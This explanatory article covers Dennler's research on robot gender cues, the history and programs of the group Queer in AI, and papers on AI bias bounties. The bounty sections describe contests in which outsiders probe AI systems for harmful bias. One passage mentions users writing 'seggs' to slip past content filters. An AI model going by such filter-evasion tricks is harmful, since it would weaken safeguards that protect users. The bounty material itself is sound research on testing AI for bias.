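Dennler and colleagues most favor giving users control over a robot's gender cues. A pitch setting and a set of clothes are cheap, and they let people without engineering skills change a robot's identity, including people whom robot designers usually overlook. Users could also mix masculine and feminine cues, which the video study suggests would not make the robot less likable. This approach fits Dennler's work on learning user preferences. However, users may choose stereotypical cues, such as a feminine voice for a robot that takes orders. None of these studies let people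 choose a robot's gender cues, so they don't show how often that would happen.

For an assistive robot in someone's home, user choice still seems the best of these options, because the person who chooses the voice has to live with it. It makes less sense for a hotel receptionist robot, which serves hundreds of guests who can't each pick a voice. Its designers would do better to test the finished robot on guests while it works, since Quori's ratings changed so much between a picture and a video.

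## What has Dennler done and argued with Queer in AI?

Queer in AI started in 2017 with an informal meetup at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Its volunteers organize mostly over Slack. They run workshops and socials at conferences, mentor students and help pay for graduate school applications. Its stated mission is to raise awareness of queer issues in AI, foster a community of queer researchers and celebrate their work.

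The group has grown quickly. *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), a paper by its organizers on managing AI risks, reported an online community of over 500. USC Viterbi reported about 870 members in 47 countries in June 2023. An undated page from Queer in Robotics, an offshoot that shares the same Slack, puts the number at more than 1,500, though some of those people may no longer take part. Queer in AI held a day-long event at NeurIPS in December 2025 and a social at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in 2026.

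### From volunteer to organizer

Dennler discovered Queer in AI at NeurIPS in 2019, where he was demonstrating his hair-combing robot. In June 2022, he and nine others organized a session called "Community Ownership of Queer Data and Models" at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. His CV lists the session in Chicago, but the conference was in Seoul. He has been a core organizer of Queer in AI since June 2023. He organizes socials for queer roboticists, helps students apply to graduate programs, and documents the group's procedures so that other groups can copy them.

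Roboticists within Queer in AI started Queer in Robotics in 2023 for people whose research falls outside AI. The brief history on its website doesn't name the founders, but RobIn Lab, a robotics group at the University of Texas at Austin, credits Roberto Martín-Martín and Ruchira Ray, with partners at other universities. Dennler may have been one of those partners, since he became a core organizer that year, but his CV doesn't list him as a co-founder. He was fourth of seven authors on *Launching Queer in Robotics* (Korpan, Ray and colleagues, 2024), the article that introduced the group to the field. He and his co-authors wrote that Queer in AI and a similar group in human-computer interaction had made queer researchers feel they belonged, and that they wanted the same for robotics.

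Dennler was the lead organizer of the group's workshop at the robotics conference ICRA in Atlanta on 21 May 2025. The program included two-minute talks and a panel of queer academics on mentorship, advocacy and getting by in professional settings. Some countries don't protect queer researchers from discrimination, so Queer in Robotics banned recording and required explicit consent before publishing anything about a participant. Four other people organized the Queer in Robotics workshop at ICRA in June 2026.

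### The case study

*Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), the group's best-known paper, presents the organization as a case study in participatory AI, which means designing or governing AI systems with the people they affect. It won a best paper award at FAccT, though Dennler's publication page wrongly lists it under AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Dennler was one of 49 named authors, so the paper is better evidence of the group's views than of his own.

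Queer in AI has three principles: decentralization, intersectionality and community leadership. For its first two years, it had a president and officers. The organizers dropped this structure because no small group could represent all queer people, and because prominent queer activists often face harassment. Any member can now join the planning, and all but four of the 49 active Slack channels are public. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism combine and make each other worse. In practice, the group tries to let its most marginalized members shape its programs. Community leadership means members start projects themselves, often after someone describes a bad experience on Slack.

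Ovalle and colleagues examine four programs. The largest by spending helps queer students pay for graduate school applications, which can cost over $1,000 in fees and tests. It gave about $128,000 to 160 people between 2020 and early 2023, without asking them to prove that they deserved it. The second program organizes conference events, and had held 13 workshops and 35 socials by the end of 2022.

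The other two try to change how institutions behave. When conferences moved online during the pandemic, some registration systems required legal names, and some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian". Queer in AI helped conferences fix these problems and wrote a guide to avoiding them. It also campaigned for publishers to let transgender authors change their names on old papers. Its volunteers built a tool that checks a paper's citations against online databases and flags author lists that don't match, which can catch a cited author's former name before the paper is published.

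The evidence for these programs comes mostly from the group's own surveys. In the 2021–22 survey, which 252 people answered, 77% said a lack of community had been an obstacle to becoming an AI practitioner. Members rated how welcome they felt as 3.38 out of 5 at AI conferences and 4.16 at Queer in AI's workshops. People who feel at home in the group are probably more likely to attend its workshops and answer its surveys, so the true gap may be smaller.

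The financial aid has clearer effects. Of the 160 recipients, 46 answered a feedback survey, and 40% of those respondents said the money had kept them from skipping groceries or bills. Most said it let them apply to more programs, about six more on average. Even if the other recipients benefited much less, that is a good return on roughly $800 per person.

Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge several problems at Queer in AI. Experienced organizers still have more power than newcomers, partly because someone has to handle private information. Meetings are in English and usually suit American and European time zones. Volunteers report exhaustion, and the guide for conferences has had only modest uptake. The aid program also sends money to rich universities and testing companies whose fees the organizers would like to abolish.

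Funding is the most awkward problem for Queer in AI, which wants to be independent but still depends on the industry it criticizes. In 2022, corporate sponsors provided $78,000 of its income, while donations and grants provided about $19,000. The group has turned down some sponsors on ethical grounds, and it dropped Google in 2021, which cost it $20,000 a year.

### The workshop on bias bounties

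Dennler had a much larger part in *Bound by the Bounty*, a paper about bias bounties, which reward outsiders for finding harmful bias in an AI system, much as software companies pay people who report security flaws. Twitter ran the first in 2021, on its tool for cropping photo previews. Participants had a week to find harms and compete for $7,000 in prizes, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). The judges gave more points for harms that affected more users, which discouraged people from looking for biases against small groups such as transgender users.

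Some of the paper's authors had entered Twitter's contest and found that its scoring missed common harms to queer people. They wanted to design better scoring, so they held a workshop at FAccT in 2022. This was probably the session listed on Dennler's CV, since eight of his nine co-organizers also co-wrote the paper.

For *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues worked with nine teams of about three to five people. Six teams met in person and three met online, each for three hours with an organizer facilitating. Teams could either list the ways an AI system, such as the image generator DALL-E, might harm queer people, or look for gaps in an existing framework for classifying harms. Afterwards, the researchers independently labeled the ideas in the teams' notes, then grouped them into themes together until they agreed.

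| Theme | Concern | Teams (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to queer people | Misrepresentation by algorithms | 7 |
| | Risks of using AI or joining a bounty | 6 |
| | Data collection that excludes queer people | 5 |
| | Censorship | 4 |
| Control | Norms that favor privileged groups | 4 |
| | Ignoring social context | 3 |
| | Unfair allocation of resources | 2 |
| Accountability | Ownership and incentives | 2 |
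| | How to run a bounty | 2 |
| Limits of bounties | Whether they work | 3 |
| | Technical barriers | 3 |

The most common complaint was that AI systems force people into categories that don't fit them or that stop fitting later. Participants didn't want to abolish categories. One team said that linking yourself to a recognized identity can be affirming, but that a clothing site that asks for your gender may reinforce the idea that clothes are gendered. Another team preferred letting users state their gender over having companies guess it.

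Several harms came from systems treating queer people as too visible or not visible enough. Participants mentioned that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with other companies. They described writing "seggs" for "sex" to get past content filters, while disguised hate speech went undetected.

A bounty can also harm the people who take part. Someone who reports a bias they experienced may reveal that they are queer, and queer participants who search for biases have to read abuse aimed at people like them. One team suggested anonymous reports and a "digital toolkit" on internet safety and the risks of sharing data.

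### Who should run a bounty?

Participants distrusted companies as bounty hosts. A company that hosts a bounty decides what counts as harm, and it may prefer not to find harms that could get it sued. It also has little financial reason to care about a small group of users. It usually holds the bounty after releasing the system, so participants can suggest improvements but can't stop the project, even though one team said that the right answer is often "you should not be doing this."

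As their main alternative, the teams proposed that the affected communities run bounties themselves, with the power to veto a system. Companies could supply the tools, and trusted local organizations could look after the data. One team also proposed focus groups to give feedback before development begins.

Dennler and colleagues propose a community-owned bounty, which would still be a public contest with prizes, but the community would organize it and decide whether a bounty suited the system at all. They acknowledge that many companies don't give outsiders access to their systems and that marginalized communities have less money. They suggest outside grants and, in the longer term, treating the work as mutual aid, in which people contribute because their community benefits.

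The paper offers less support for community ownership than its conclusion implies. Dennler and colleagues write that "many participants" questioned who owns bounties, but they count two teams out of nine as raising that concern. They also say the teams reached similar critiques whichever starting point they chose. But every team they quote on accountability or the limits of bounties met online, and the online teams had all chosen to critique existing frameworks. The in-person teams all started from AI systems and said more about those, although one asked who gets to define fairness.

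Dennler and colleagues note that the participants all attended an academic conference, spoke English and knew enough about technology to scrutinize AI systems. The organizers didn't record how many were queer. The workshop is a good source of objections to bounties, but it can't show how common those objections are among queer people.

### The case for bounties

Dennler and colleagues say that bounties "cannot" be effective unless communities own them. This is wrong if "effective" means finding real biases. In 2024, the US Department of Defense held a bounty on an open-source language model. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Twitter gave one of its prizes to someone who showed that its cropping tool favored emoji with light skin.

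These examples come from the 2025 survey, which found only five bounty programs from 2021 to 2024, all by American organizations. Sergej Kucenko and colleagues call for more organizations to adopt bias bounties, but I don't think this shows much change of mind on Dennler's part. Kucenko did the search and wrote the first draft, while Dennler, second of three authors, checked parts of it, including the summary of *Bound by the Bounty*, and helped edit. The survey also keeps much of the earlier criticism, though they recommend trying bounties that companies and users design together, a milder demand than community ownership.

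Some of the survey's findings support the workshop participants. Four of the five programs were open to the public, but the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Like Twitter's bounty, a mathematical framework for bounties by Globus-Harris and colleagues can tie payment to the number of people affected. Participants submit a group for which a model performs badly, along with a better model for that group, and the reward can depend on both the improvement and the group's size. Rewarding group size makes sense for reducing total errors, but it gives people less reason to look for errors that affect few users.

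Kucenko and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the programs, so their survey can't show whether bounties lead to lasting fixes. Twitter had partly retired its cropping tool before the contest and never held another public bias bounty.

Companies rarely hold bounties, which is a bigger obstacle to both proposals. Twitter was the only company in the survey that had held one on its own AI tool. Companies may fear bad publicity, many false reports or the cost of rebuilding a model. Giving communities control would probably make companies more reluctant.

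Communities could avoid this problem by starting with models that anyone can download. The Department of Defense offered $24,000 in prizes, about a quarter of what Queer in AI spent in 2022, so a group of that size could perhaps afford a smaller contest. Two nonprofits have already held their own bounties. The developer would still have to fix whatever participants found, but it could no longer choose what counted as harm. I think this is the most promising version of the paper's proposal, and company bounties would still be worth having alongside it.

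### Dennler's stated views on AI

In the June 2023 interview with USC Viterbi, Dennler said that people in power go wrong with AI when they assume that everything can be reduced to numbers or that categories are fixed. He said that many queer people's understanding of gender identity is "always changing", and that many AI systems can't adapt as their users change. Four of the workshop teams had made a similar point.

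Dennler's own preference-learning methods are quantitative, so he presumably doesn't object to all quantification. His complaint applies better to systems that assign someone a label and keep it. A user can correct one of his robots but may not know that a shopping site has guessed their gender.

In the interview, he gave the related example of research that predicts gender or sexuality from faces to recommend products. He said this "runs a pretty big risk of misgendering people." The FAccT case study goes further and argues that neither people nor machines can detect sexuality from a face, so making such a system fairer would not help.

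Dennler also argued that queer people who help build AI can spot harmful uses and change how a team understands the problem. The organizers of the bounty workshop, for example, asked for better scoring, but some participants questioned whether certain systems should exist. He also said that it was becoming easier for marginalized communities to take part in AI.

Dennler also co-wrote the October 2025 survey, a later work on AI governance. The survey is about bias and mentions bounties for AI safety problems only as a related approach to learn from. Queer in AI set out its own approach to AI risk in *Rebuilding Trust*, but Dennler did not co-write that paper, so its positions are not necessarily his.
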